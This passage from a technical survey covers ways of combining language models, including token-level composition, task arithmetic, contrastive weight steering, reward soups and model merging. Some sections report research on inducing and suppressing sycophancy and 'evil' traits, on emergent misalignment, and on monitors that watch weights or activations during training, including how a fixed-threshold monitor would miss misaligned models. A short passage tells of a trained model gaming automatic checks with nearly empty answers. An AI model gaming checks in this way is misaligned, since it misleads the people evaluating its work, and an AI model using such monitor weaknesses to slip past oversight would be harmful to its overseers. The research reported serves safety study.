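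A bare product has no such neutral case. Its step total is small wherever many next tokens are plausible, even if the models agree completely, which helps explain why "a great guy" has a low sequence-level score. The physicist-and-author test therefore probably overstates the mismatch for components that each changed a different part of the reference's behavior.

Hamidieh and colleagues measured the mismatch directly for finetuned components. Each component was a copy of Qwen3-0.6B trained by reinforcement learning on one simple text property, such as formality or vocabulary diversity. For each of 16 prompts, they drew 64 responses by token-level composition, then weighted the responses by their step totals to estimate the sequence-level product. They compared both distributions with that of a model trained on the combined reward. In the table, a distance of 0 means a perfect match to that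 model, and 1 means no closer to it than the reference. Strength is the factor that multiplies all the coefficients.

| Rewards combined | Strength | Effective share of the samples | Distance, token-level | Distance, sequence-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 53% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 48% | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 34% | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 20% | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1 | 21% | 0.45 | 0.61 |
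| 8 | 2 | 11% | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The effective share falls as the builder adds components because the two distributions become more different. But the weighting changed the average reward by at most 0.03 standard deviations, and it moved the result further from the trained model in all six settings, significantly in five. This is probably because real training does not reach the theoretical optimum, so approximating that optimum more closely does not necessarily predict the trained model better.

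This is the most relevant evidence for a builder who combines finetuned models, and it favors the method that needs less compute. But the responses were at most 96 tokens long, and a model can make its text more formal one word at a time, without planning ahead. The gap could matter more when the reward is for a correct proof or a working program, because those depend on how early choices affect later ones. Also, at an effective share of 11 percent, 64 responses carry only about as much information as seven.

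Long texts also make the correction harder to compute. The number of samples needed for weighting grows exponentially with the divergence between the two distributions. Hamidieh and colleagues measured a divergence of 2.72 nats (units of natural logarithm) per response in the setting shown in the last row of the table. If divergence grew in proportion to length, a 500-token response would reach about 14 nats, and weighting complete responses would require on the order of a million samples. Resampling during generation can reduce this number, but it cannot recover a good beginning that none of the particles contains.

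With subtraction, dividing by an anti-expert's probabilities can make a step total very large. In the earlier example with a kind word, a rude word and a nonsense token, the total at an alpha of 2 is about 104, almost all of it from the nonsense token. Sequential Monte Carlo would multiply the weight of every particle that reached this point by about 104 and then copy those particles, so the plausibility cutoff has to come before the weighting.

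A builder can check with little extra computation whether the difference between token-level and sequence-level composition matters for a particular model. A token-level program already computes the step totals when it rescales, so it can record their product for each response. If these products vary little among responses to the same prompt, token-level composition is already close to the sequence-level product. If they vary a lot, the builder can weight a few dozen responses by them and check whether the relevant scores change before using sequential Monte Carlo.

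## Adding and subtracting weight changes

Every method so far runs several models for each token. Someone who has the component models' weights can instead do the arithmetic once and save the result as an ordinary model. This arithmetic uses task vectors. A task vector is a finetuned model's weights minus the reference model's, so it gives the size and direction of the change to each weight.

Task arithmetic scales task vectors and adds them to the reference:

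composed weights = reference + a × task vector A + b × task vector B

With a single task vector, a coefficient of 1 gives the finetuned model, 0.5 moves the weights half as far, and 2 moves them twice as far. A negative coefficient (negation) moves the weights in the opposite direction, to try to remove what finetuning would have taught the model. Adding two task vectors, each with a coefficient of 0.5, gives the average of the two finetuned models.

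The components need a shared reference so that their features line up when their weights are added. As Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, reordering the units inside a layer, together with their connections, leaves a network's outputs unchanged. Two networks trained from scratch can therefore store the same feature in different places, and adding their weights mixes unrelated features. Finetuning from a shared reference mostly keeps each feature where it was.

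### Why adding weights resembles adding logits

For a fixed text, each logit is a function of the model's weights. Its gradient g lists how fast the logit changes as each weight changes. If finetuning changes the weights by a small amount A, the logit shifts by approximately g · A, which means multiplying each weight's change by its entry in g and adding up the results. For two task vectors A and B,

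g · (A + B) = g · A + g · B

Adding the task vectors therefore shifts each logit by the sum of the shifts that the two finetuning runs caused separately. So to first order, task arithmetic gives the same next-token probabilities as the product formula applied token by token.

The two methods part at the second order. Let H be the table of second derivatives, which records how changing one weight alters the effect of changing another. Adding weights with coefficients a and b shifts the logit by approximately

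a(g·A) + b(g·B) + ½a²(A·HA) + ½b²(B·HB) + ab(A·HB)

while adding the logit changes shifts it by

a(g·A) + b(g·B) + ½a(A·HA) + ½b(B·HB)

Only adding weights produces the cross-effect ab(A·HB) between the components. It also squares the coefficients in the second-order terms, so the two methods differ even for a single component unless its coefficient is 0 or 1.

A network with two weights, u and v, shows both differences. Its only logit is u × v, and both weights are 1 in the reference.

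| Finetuning and coefficients | Shift in the logit, adding weights | Shift in the logit, adding outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A raises u by 0.1, B raises v by 0.1, both coefficients 1 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| A raises u by 1, B raises v by 1, both coefficients 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A raises both weights by 0.5, coefficient 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| The same, coefficient 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| The same, coefficient −1 | −0.75 | −1.25 |

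From the first row to the second, the weight changes grow tenfold and the cross-effect grows a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1. In the last row, negating the task vector lowers the logit by less than finetuning raised it. If the curvature had the opposite sign, negation would lower the logit by more than finetuning raised it. Negation therefore has only approximately the opposite effect of finetuning.

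Experiments have to determine how small the changes must be. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) moved the weights of one layer of Qwen3-4B in the direction that raises a chosen logit fastest. The first-order prediction held for small and moderate steps but failed for very large ones. This is encouraging but indirect evidence about finetuning, which changes many layers at once, in directions that suit a whole dataset.

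In a comparison closer to practice, Ilharco and colleagues averaged the weights of pairs of finetuned image classifiers and, separately, the same pairs' outputs. The two methods' accuracies had a correlation of 0.99, and averaging outputs was slightly more accurate. Models can have similar accuracy but different logits, so the correlation doesn't show that the cross-effects were small. They also found that training with a higher learning rate hurt sums of task vectors more than it hurt the individual models, as one would expect if it produces larger weight changes.

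The higher-order terms are not always harmful. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced finetuned versions of the image model CLIP with linear approximations, in which the cross-effects vanish. Adding task vectors then gave much lower accuracy, so the higher-order terms must have contributed to the original result. But negation worked better in the linear versions, which fits the last row of the table.

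Adding task vectors is similarly linked to training on several datasets at once. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) starts from the fact that after one step of plain gradient descent, a task vector is the negative gradient of the training loss times the learning rate. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so adding two one-step task vectors is the same as taking one step on the sum of both datasets' losses. From the second step on, joint training computes each dataset's gradient at weights already changed by training on the other dataset, while separate runs do not. The resulting difference depends on the curvature of the loss. With Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, the equality fails even at the first step, because that step keeps little more than the sign of each gradient entry.

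### Early results with task vectors

To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues finetuned it on highly toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. They then generated 1,000 texts from the opening "I don't care if this is controversial". The next table also gives each model's perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
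| GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Finetuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Finetuned on harmless comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained to make toxic comments less likely | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

Subtraction reduced toxic output more than finetuning on harmless comments did, and unlike the training in the last row, it didn't destroy the model's ability to predict text. The direction of the weight change matters, since a change of the same size in a random direction had no effect. The small rise in perplexity is less informative, because Ilharco and colleagues chose the largest coefficient that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original. Subtraction was less effective in smaller models, cutting the toxic share only from 3.7 to 2.5 percent for GPT-2 Small.

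Their image experiments suggest a more serious limit. The more finetuning had improved a classifier's accuracy on a task, the more negation reduced that accuracy. If a model already has a behavior at full strength, further training on that behavior changes little, so the task vector gives a poor direction for removing it. Negation may therefore be least effective on models that show an unwanted behavior most strongly, even though they need it most.

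"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tested addition by finetuning CLIP separately on eight image classification tasks. Adding two task vectors kept 98.9 percent of the separately finetuned models' accuracy on average, and adding all eight kept 91.2 percent. A single model trained on all eight tasks together reached 99.4 percent. In a smaller test with language models downloaded from a public site, pairs kept 96.7 percent.

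Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, explains that the curve in the paper's best-known graph rises because adding task vectors makes the composed model cover more tasks, not because the addition gets more accurate. The graph averages accuracy over all eight tasks, including those whose task vectors are missing from the sum. When the sum contains two task vectors, six of the eight scores come from tasks that nobody tried to improve. An appendix to the original paper averages over the added tasks only, and by that measure the gap between the composed models and the specialists widens as task vectors are added. Nadaf also cautions that these results are for fully finetuned image classifiers, while builders of language models often use low-rank adapters, which restrict training to a compact set of weight changes.

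Ilharco and colleagues also combined addition and subtraction to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labeled Yelp data. They started with the task vector from a model finetuned on labeled Amazon reviews, added the vector from a model trained to predict Yelp text, and subtracted the vector from one trained to predict Amazon text. With the language model T5-small, this raised accuracy from 88.6 percent for the Amazon classifier to 89.9 percent, while training on labeled Yelp reviews gave 91.1 percent. Both text-prediction vectors presumably include many of the changes that training on any reviews would produce, and the subtraction cancels these.

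### Personality traits and what negation removes

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, applied task arithmetic to a more recent chat model, Llama 3.1 8B. They finetuned ten copies on dialogues, one for the high and one for the low level of each of five personality traits. They then interviewed the composed models with a standard personality questionnaire, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

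Scaling a single vector worked well. With coefficients from 0.1 to 2, the correlation between the coefficient and the trait's score was above 0.9, and agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. At coefficients above 1, the trait became stronger than in the finetuned model, while scores on an instruction-following test stayed stable.

Sun and colleagues' figures show all five scores falling whichever task vector they subtracted. Yet they write that subtracting the low-trait vector raised the score, as would be expected if a task vector held only its trait.

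| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| High-trait vector subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Low-trait vector subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

This may be partly because subtraction removed some of the composed models' ability to talk like a person. Their answers included disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". All ten finetuning runs used casual dialogue, and their task vectors had cosine similarities above 0.3 (0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction), so each vector probably contains a shared conversational part along with its trait.

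The overlap also made it harder to control several traits at once. When the researchers added five vectors, the average correlation between coefficients and scores fell to 0.58. TIES and DARE are two common methods for handling conflicting updates. TIES zeroes each task vector's smallest changes, chooses one sign for each weight and merges only the changes with that sign. DARE drops a random share of each vector's changes and scales up the rest to compensate. In this experiment, TIES alone left the correlation at 0.58, while DARE alone raised it to 0.65.

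### Contrastive weight steering

Subtraction can cancel such a shared part, as it canceled the commenters' style in DEXPERTS. Suppose one finetuning run changes the weights by shared + trait and another changes them by shared − trait. Negating the second change gives trait − shared, which damages whatever the shared part supports. Subtracting the second change from the first gives 2 × trait.

Fierro and Roger (2025) built a method on this idea, contrastive weight steering, in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. A builder runs two small finetunes, one that induces a behavior and one that induces its opposite, and adds or removes the difference:

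composed weights = model + k × (weights trained for the trait − weights trained against it)

To first order, adding and subtracting weight changes implements the DEXPERTS formula in a single network. The reference model's weights cancel out of the resulting weight direction, so the builder can also apply that direction to another model finetuned from the same reference.

Fierro and Roger used the method to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, and to induce misalignment. They compared it with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs. In situations unlike the training data, weight steering often changed behavior more than activation steering did before harming general capabilities. They also applied weight steering to models that had become more sycophantic, or more willing to answer harmful requests,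 after finetuning for a particular task. This partly reversed both side effects and preserved the improvement on the task.

A later test by another group supports the claim about strength, but the side effects were worse. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to amplify and suppress three traits: evil, hallucination (making up facts) and sycophancy. They tuned each method to amplify the trait as much as possible while keeping the answers coherent, then reversed the method's sign to suppress the trait and prompted the model to show it. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. The last column gives accuracy on school mathematics after contrastive steering. Without any edits, accuracy was 77.1 for Llama and 78.5 for Qwen.

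| Model and trait | Trait score, no edit | Activation steering | Ordinary task vector | Contrastive steering | Mathematics, contrastive steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, evil | 95.4 | 58.7 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 97.5 | 79.1 | 26.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 92.1 | 53.7 | 32.3 | 24.9 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, evil | 69.9 | 12.8 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
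| Qwen2.5 7B, hallucination | 79.9 | 38.6 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, sycophancy | 64.7 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 80.4 |

Contrastive steering suppressed the trait more than an ordinary task vector in all six cases. For amplification, each method did better in three cases. The shared-part explanation predicts this pattern, since adding a shared ability to converse does little harm but subtracting it does a lot.

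In two cases, however, contrastive steering ruined the model's performance in mathematics. After the edit to remove its tendency to hallucinate, Llama solved almost none of the problems, although its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell only from 68.3 to 64.2. The edit may have damaged the ability to write out a solution more than the underlying knowledge. A smaller coefficient might have avoided the collapse, because Perin and colleagues chose the coefficient for amplification, without using mathematics scores, and reused it here. The coherence score did not predict the problem, so a builder should test each sign and size of an edit on tasks unrelated to the trait.

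Their own method needs no finetuning. It takes an activation steering vector and changes selected weight matrices so that their typical output moves along that vector. It suppressed the trait more than contrastive steering did in four of the six cases, and lowered mathematics accuracy by less than a point in five. They ran the comparison to promote this method, so its lead over the others should be treated with some caution. The collapses in mathematics accuracy are still a good reason to be careful with contrastive steering at high strength.

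Because the test prompted the models to show each trait, it leaves open whether the same edits would remove a trait installed by finetuning. Nadaf tried to remove such a trait from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had become broadly misaligned after finetuning on narrow bad advice, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Nadaf found activation directions that represent a reckless speaker and tried three ways of removing the matching directions from the weights, but all three failed. In one attempt, the part to be subtracted was only 0.3 percent of the weight change. In another, a new search found about 97 percent of the direction back inside the space the edit had cleared.

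These edits applied directions found in the activations to the weights, whereas Fierro and Roger take their directions from differences between finetuned weights. Nadaf did not edit the trained models along weight-difference directions, so contrastive steering could still work better. But suppressing a trait under one set of prompts is weak evidence that the trait is gone.

### Watching the weights during training

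The same direction can be used to monitor training. Fierro and Roger compared finetuning updates with an "evil" weight direction and found preliminary evidence that a high similarity can reveal emergent misalignment. The usual measure is the cosine similarity:

similarity = (update · evil direction) / (length of update × length of evil direction)

This method is appealing because an overseer doesn't have to find a prompt that triggers the bad behavior. A model that misbehaves only in rare situations could pass every behavioral test and still have weights that moved in a suspicious direction.

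The similarity is hard to interpret. Nadaf measured the similarity between various weight changes and the gradient of a misalignment score, averaged over many questions. The first training step on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment, scored 0.019, which is small but far above the score of about 0.000003 for a random direction. However, the first step on harmless chat scored 0.023, and the complete weight changes of three misaligned models scored five to seven times lower than the first step on insecure code. A monitor with a fixed threshold would therefore have flagged the harmless chat and missed the misaligned models.

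Nadaf also ran a more informative matched comparison, using the same insecure code but presenting it as teaching material for a security course, a framing that had largely prevented emergent misalignment in earlier work. The first step on the original version pushed more strongly toward misaligned answers than the first step on the teaching version for 69 percent of the test questions, though the average difference was small. A gradient describes only small changes around the reference, so a direction taken from two completed finetunes might better reflect the end of training, but Nadaf did not test one.

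Monitoring activations has more evidence so far. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked how four models with 7 to 9 billion weights moved along seven activation directions related to alignment. Over 468 checkpoints from three held-out datasets, its monitors missed 1.8 percent of the dangerous cases and raised false alarms in 2.0 percent of the safe ones. On a fourth dataset, harmless finetuning also moved the model a long way, and only the pattern across all seven directions distinguished it from dangerous finetuning. An overseer who watches a single "evil" direction in the weights can't check for such a pattern, and should at least run the same measurement on a harmless finetune of similar size and format for comparison.

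## Averaging the weights of models trained on different rewards

A reward soup uses weight arithmetic to trade off several rewards, which multi-objective decoding (MOD) does by mixing outputs. Rame and colleagues proposed it because people want different trade-offs, such as a more complete summary at some cost in accuracy, and developers normally have to fix the trade-off before training. A soup lets them choose it afterwards, with only one reinforcement learning run per reward:

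1. Start from a single model that already follows instructions, and run reinforcement learning from it once for each reward.
2. Average the resulting weights, using coefficients that are zero or more and sum to 1. Try a range of coefficients on validation prompts and keep the average that scores best for the user's preferences.
3. Run that average as an ordinary model.

A soup is task arithmetic with coefficients that sum to 1, so it can only be a compromise between its components. An equal soup of five models adds one fifth of the weight change from each finetuning run to the base model.

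### The two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is linear connectivity. If component A scores 10 on some reward and component B scores 4, their equal average should score at least 7 on it. In general, for every reward R and all coefficients a and b that sum to 1,

R(a × A + b × B) ≥ a × R(A) + b × R(B)

where A and B stand for the components' weights. Song and Zheng give the older, weaker version from supervised learning, in which the loss on the straight line between two models never rises noticeably above the worse model's loss. They also give a bound that shows why a shared starting model helps. The average's loss can exceed the mean of the two models' losses by at most L/8 times the squared distance between their weights, where L is the loss's greatest curvature. Doubling the distance quadruples the possible damage.

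The second hypothesis of Rame and colleagues is that varying a soup's coefficients produces every Pareto-optimal trade-off that the same training procedure could reach. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model scores higher on one reward without scoring lower on another. If the hypothesis holds, then for any weighted sum of the rewards, some soup is optimal.

The first hypothesis can hold while the second fails. One example is a model with two weights, x and y. Reward A is −(x² + 4y²), which is highest at (0, 0), and reward B is −(4(1 − x)² + (1 − y)²), which is highest at (1, 1).

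| Model | Weights | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | (0, 0) | 0 | −5 |
| Component B | (1, 1) | −5 | 0 |
| Equal soup | (0.5, 0.5) | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Best model for the averaged reward | (0.8, 0.2) | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The soup scores well above the −2.5 that linear connectivity requires. But the model in the last row scores higher on both rewards, and averaging the components can't produce that model because it isn't on the line between them. Reward B depends mostly on x and reward A mostly on y, but averaging moves both weights by the same proportion. Rame and colleagues bound this kind of loss for quadratic rewards. They justify this simplification by noting that finetuning moves the weights only a small distance.

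Shi and colleagues proved that, even with the usual KL penalty, there are cases in which no average of the components' weights is optimal for the combined reward. They also point out that flipping the signs of two matrices in an attention layer leaves its behavior unchanged, because only the product of the matrices matters, but averaging the layer with its flipped copy cancels both matrices. Finetuning from a shared starting point is unlikely to flip signs this way. If the components differ only in the last linear layer, though, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their logits.

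### The 2023 experiments

Rame and colleagues used two reward models for most of their text tasks. For summaries, one scored completeness and the other factual accuracy. The soups' rewards were above the straight line between those of the two specialists, as the first hypothesis predicts.

To test the second, they trained more models on weighted sums of the two rewards and measured the area between each method's curve and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. The soups had a larger area than the retrained models on news articles (0.367 against 0.340) and a slightly smaller one on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186). In image captioning, both methods had an area of 0.140. Soups did better than retraining in image generation, but a simulated humanoid trained on an even mix of a risky and a cautious walking reward slightly outperformed the soups.

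These results support using soups when rewards conflict only mildly. In the question-answering, review and assistant tasks, both reward models scored answers for adequacy and differed mainly in how their developers had built them. Training and evaluation used the same reward models, so a soup that exploited their mistakes would still have scored well.

### A product of experts over weights

In the two-weight example, an average that uses different proportions for x and y reaches the best model. Reward B depends on x four times as strongly as reward A does, so the average takes four fifths of B's value for x and one fifth of A's, which gives 0.8. The proportions are reversed for y, which gives 0.2.

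Bui, Le Van and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging as Probabilistic Inference in Fine-Tuning Parameter Space*, derive such rules by treating each component as evidence about what the merged weights should be. Each component defines a probability distribution over possible weights, centered on its own. The distribution is narrow where the component's value matters and wide where other values would do nearly as well. Multiplying the distributions and taking the most probable point gives the merged model. If they are bell curves and each weight is independent of the others, the result for each weight is

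merged value = sum of (precision × component's value) / sum of precisions

where precision is one divided by the variance. Equal precisions give the plain average. Estimating them from how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight gives an older method, Fisher-weighted averaging.

Weight averaging is a product of experts in which the distributions being multiplied are over the merged model's weights rather than its text. In a product over text, a component can rule out a token by giving it almost no probability. It can't do this when weights are averaged, because the merged weights end up somewhere between the components' weights and the network may still produce the token.

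Bui and colleagues argue for replacing bell curves with Cauchy distributions, which allow for more extreme values. They merged seven image classifiers and measured how far the result was from each component along that component's own task vector. Large gaps were much more common than a bell curve predicts. A component's pull on the merged model is proportional to the gap r with a bell curve, but to r / (γ² + r²) with a Cauchy distribution, so the Cauchy pull weakens once the gap exceeds the chosen scale γ.

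They report better merged models on vision and language tests. The plots are weaker evidence, because they pool the gaps from all layers, and pooling bell curves of different widths also produces many extreme values. Reducing an outlier's influence is risky when it is the only component trained for something essential, such as refusing harmful requests.

### Merging against joint reinforcement learning

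Many developers want a single model with several skills rather than an adjustable trade-off. They can train a separate model for each skill and merge the weights, or run reinforcement learning on all the rewards at once.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared these approaches using a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model and five domains: mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. The table gives the average score over nine tests. Distillation here means further training the model to match the specialists' probabilities on text it generates itself.

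| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.0 |
| Plain average of the five specialists | 53.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 60.2 |
| TIES | 61.0 |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 61.2 |
| Distillation from the five specialists | 61.6 |

The plain average, a reward soup with equal coefficients, achieved less than half of the joint run's gain. Task arithmetic differs from it only in the size of the coefficients, so shrinking every weight change to a fifth of its size probably caused most of the shortfall. Averaging gives up performance unnecessarily when the skills don't conflict.

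TIES matched the joint run, but training the five specialists took about 15,800 GPU hours, compared with 10,100 for the joint run. When each specialist was trained for only 200 steps, so that their total matched the joint run's 1,000, the merged model scored 57.0. The joint run's one clear disadvantage was in judging whether the model's own reasoning supported a correct answer. The jointly trained model averaged 58.1 on this, compared with 82.3 for the merged model and 83.3 for the starting model.

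Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) had more trouble with joint training in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*. They work at T-Tech, which needed one model for the mostly Russian-language requests from its internal applications. They started from a shared version of Qwen3-32B and trained specialists for general dialogue, instruction following and function calling (using software tools).

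| Model | Dialogue | Instruction following | Function calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start | 66.0 | 78.7 | 58.2 |
| Specialist in that skill | 70.7 | 82.7 | 66.7 |
| Merged model | 69.6 | 79.9 | 66.0 |
| Joint run | 70.3 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
| Joint run from the dialogue specialist, 1.7 times the budget | 70.5 | 78.6 | 65.3 |

The merged model kept about 90 percent of the specialist's gain in function calling but only 30 percent in instruction following. Ordinary joint training left instruction following worse than at the start. Each reward also had a different loophole. For example, the instruction-following model learned to write nearly empty answers that passed the automatic checks, and the function-calling model learned to call a tool in uncertain cases. Separate training let the developers fix each problem without disturbing the other skills.

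The two papers differ on how much conflicting rewards hurt joint training. The kinds of reward they used can't fully explain the difference. In T-Tech's tests on a smaller model, joint training on just two automatically checkable rewards, the kind used in *To Mix or To Merge*, also lowered the function-calling score, from 61.2 to 54.5. A developer who can afford a small joint run should therefore try one before choosing a method.

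McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, compared merging with joint training on AppWorld, where a model completes tasks in simulated apps. One Qwen3-8B specialist was trained on easy tasks, another on medium tasks, and a joint model on both. McClendon merged the specialists with TIES and with RAM+, a variant of the method from *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026). That paper argues that reinforcement learning changes relatively few weights, so ordinary merging dilutes the changes. RAM+ averages the changes that both specialists made and slightly strengthens those that only one made.

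| Model | Tasks completed | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-task specialist | 12.5% | 0.38 |
| Medium-task specialist | 13.7% | 0.52 |
| TIES merge | 14.3% | 0.45 |
| RAM+ merge | 15.5% | 0.46 |
| Joint model | 16.1% | 0.54 |

McClendon concludes that merging matches joint training on completed tasks, but the same reasoning would imply that the unmerged specialists match it too. The test had only 168 tasks, and none of the differences in the middle column is statistically significant, including those between the joint model and the specialists.

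Partial credit, the share of a task's checks that a model passes, is a more sensitive measure. Both merges scored significantly lower on it than the joint model and the medium-task specialist. McClendon advises against treating this as evidence that merging hurts performance, partly because the merges completed more tasks than that specialist. TIES completed only one more and RAM+ three more, so this is a weak reason to dismiss the result. McClendon trained each model only once, which is a better reason for caution.

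The effect of merging also depends on how the specialists were trained. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) found that merging with TIES reduced performance by an average of 7.1 percent for models trained by reinforcement learning and 19 percent for models trained on worked examples. With plain averaging, the losses were 17 and 22 percent. Older results for supervised models may therefore overstate how much merging harms models trained by reinforcement learning.

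### Merging in production

T-Tech's merged model now handles 116 million requests a month from more than 200 applications, about half the traffic on the company's platform. The developers combined the specialists with SLERP, which interpolates between two models at a time along an arc instead of a straight line. Merging the dialogue specialist last gave a dialogue score of 69.0, compared with 65.1 and 66.0 for the other two orders. They used the same coefficients in each order, so changing the order probably also changed each specialist's share of the final model. Plain averaging avoids this problem because an average of averages is still a weighted average of the original models.

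Cohere used plain weight averaging in *Command A* (2025). Separate teams started from a common instruction-following model and trained experts in areas such as code, safety and long documents. Cohere first merged experts trained on example answers. It then trained a second set from the merged model, using human preferences and similar comparisons, and merged those too. More complex methods, including SLERP and task vectors, gave no significant improvement.

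The experts sometimes damaged one another's skills, which the teams detected by leaving out one expert at a time. Even small differences in formatting could cause this. Including a little data from other domains in each expert's training helped, and Cohere concluded that consistency between experts mattered more than getting the best possible score from each. Merging took little compute, but testing each candidate took a lot because the company tracked about 500 measures. After merging, Cohere trained the model further to repair flaws and match human preferences, and reports that this stage did the most to make it respond safely and helpfully.

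Several reports from 2026 combine specialists by distillation instead of merging. *Motif 3* (2026) distilled seven specialists and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) distilled twelve. Merging can still provide the starting point for distillation. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merged five specialists in tasks involving images, then used the same specialists as teachers. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) also used merging only to initialize distillation, because it brought the student's predictions closer to the teachers'. In *To Mix or To Merge*, distillation scored only 0.6 points higher than TIES and took another 1,450 GPU hours, though that is less than a tenth of the GPU hours used to train the specialists.

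*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tries to get a similar result without training. The method runs the specialists, records the inputs to each layer, and solves for the merged weights that best reproduce the specialists' outputs on those inputs. When it was applied to a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist built from Olmo 3 7B, the merged model kept most of what each had gained and was more accurate on average than either.

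Some laboratories also average checkpoints from a single training run, which smooths out noise but doesn't combine skills. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a base model made by averaging the last six checkpoints. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that similar averages brought only small gains in German and that its developers kept the unmerged model.

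### Choosing between outputs and weights

A builder who has the components' weights can usually combine them either way. The table compares the two methods.

| | Adding outputs | Averaging weights |
|---|---|---|
| Network passes per token | One per component, plus the reference unless the coefficients sum to 1 | One |
| Models in memory | All of them | One |
| Access needed | Scores for possible next tokens | Weights |
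| Components must share | A vocabulary | An architecture and a starting model |
| Changing coefficients for one request | Change a number | Build another model |
| Quality with the same components | Usually higher | Usually lower |

Adding models' outputs generally gives better results than averaging their weights, and MOD, which adds outputs, beat soups in most comparisons. Shi and colleagues found the same in a safety experiment with four different training penalties. In image captioning, Rame and colleagues found that averaging two models' predictions beat averaging their weights but doubled the compute. Karmakar and colleagues report the main exception, but their evidence is weak.

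The gap is largest when coefficients fall outside the 0-to-1 range of an ordinary average. In the arson example, MOD still wrote readable text with a negative coefficient on harmlessness, but combining the weights with the same coefficients produced a model that only repeated the word "Start". Assuming that weights will behave like outputs is therefore especially risky when trying to reverse or exaggerate a trait.

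Running one model with averaged weights takes much less memory and computation than running all the models and combining their outputs. Three models of 7 billion weights each, stored at two bytes per weight, take up 42 gigabytes, compared with 14 for their average, and need three times the computation per token. For a service the size of T-Tech's, the extra memory and computation would be hard to justify for a modest gain in quality.

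Low-rank adapters narrow the differences between adding outputs and averaging weights. The components can share one copy of the reference model, so adding outputs needs little extra memory, though it still takes a forward pass for each component. Adapters also make it practical to change the coefficients of a weight average for each request. In each layer, the program applies the reference weights and both adapters to the same input, then adds the results with the chosen coefficients. This gives exactly the same output as a model with the combined weights.

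An adapter stores its weight change as two matrices to be multiplied together. Averaging the matrices separately is an easy mistake that gives the wrong average. If the matrices were single numbers, 1 and 1 in one adapter and 3 and 3 in the other, the weight changes would be 1 and 9, which average to 5. Averaging the matrices first gives 2 and 2, whose product is 4.

If one fixed mix will serve many requests, it makes sense to try both averaging the weights and adding the outputs, and compare the results on a few hundred validation prompts. Adding outputs requires no training, so it is an easy way to measure how much quality the weight average loses. If the loss is small, the builder can deploy the average. If the mix needs negative coefficients or models of different sizes, adding outputs is the better choice.

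## Setting the coefficients

A builder who knows the components' rewards and how much each should count can take the coefficients from the theory of combined rewards. Often, though, the builder has only a set of benchmark scores to improve, or a new reward that none of the components learned, and has to find the coefficients another way.

| Method | What the builder needs | Coefficients during generation |
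|---|---|---|
| By hand | A preferred trade-off | Fixed |
| Search | Test scores for dozens of candidate models | Fixed |
| Regression | Scores for a few responses to each of about 100 prompts | Fixed |
| Learned gate | Thousands of questions with answers a program can check | New at every token |

### By hand

Setting coefficients by hand makes sense when they represent a preference, such as how much harmlessness to give up for humor. MOD, reward soups, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) all set coefficients this way. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* trains one component for each reward and a shared component for discouraged behavior, then adds their logits.

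Although the proportions may be a matter of taste, the total of the coefficients is not. In *Model Merging in the Essential Subspace* (2026), the best shared coefficient for a sum of weight changes fell as the number of tasks grew, probably because the sum got larger. If k changes have the same length and point in unrelated directions, their sum is √k times as long as one of them, so a good starting value is 1/√k, which restores the original length. For two components, this gives 0.71 each, or 1.4 in total, compared with 0.5 each in a plain average. For eight, it gives 0.35 each, or 2.8 in total, compared with 0.125 each.

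### Searching on a validation set

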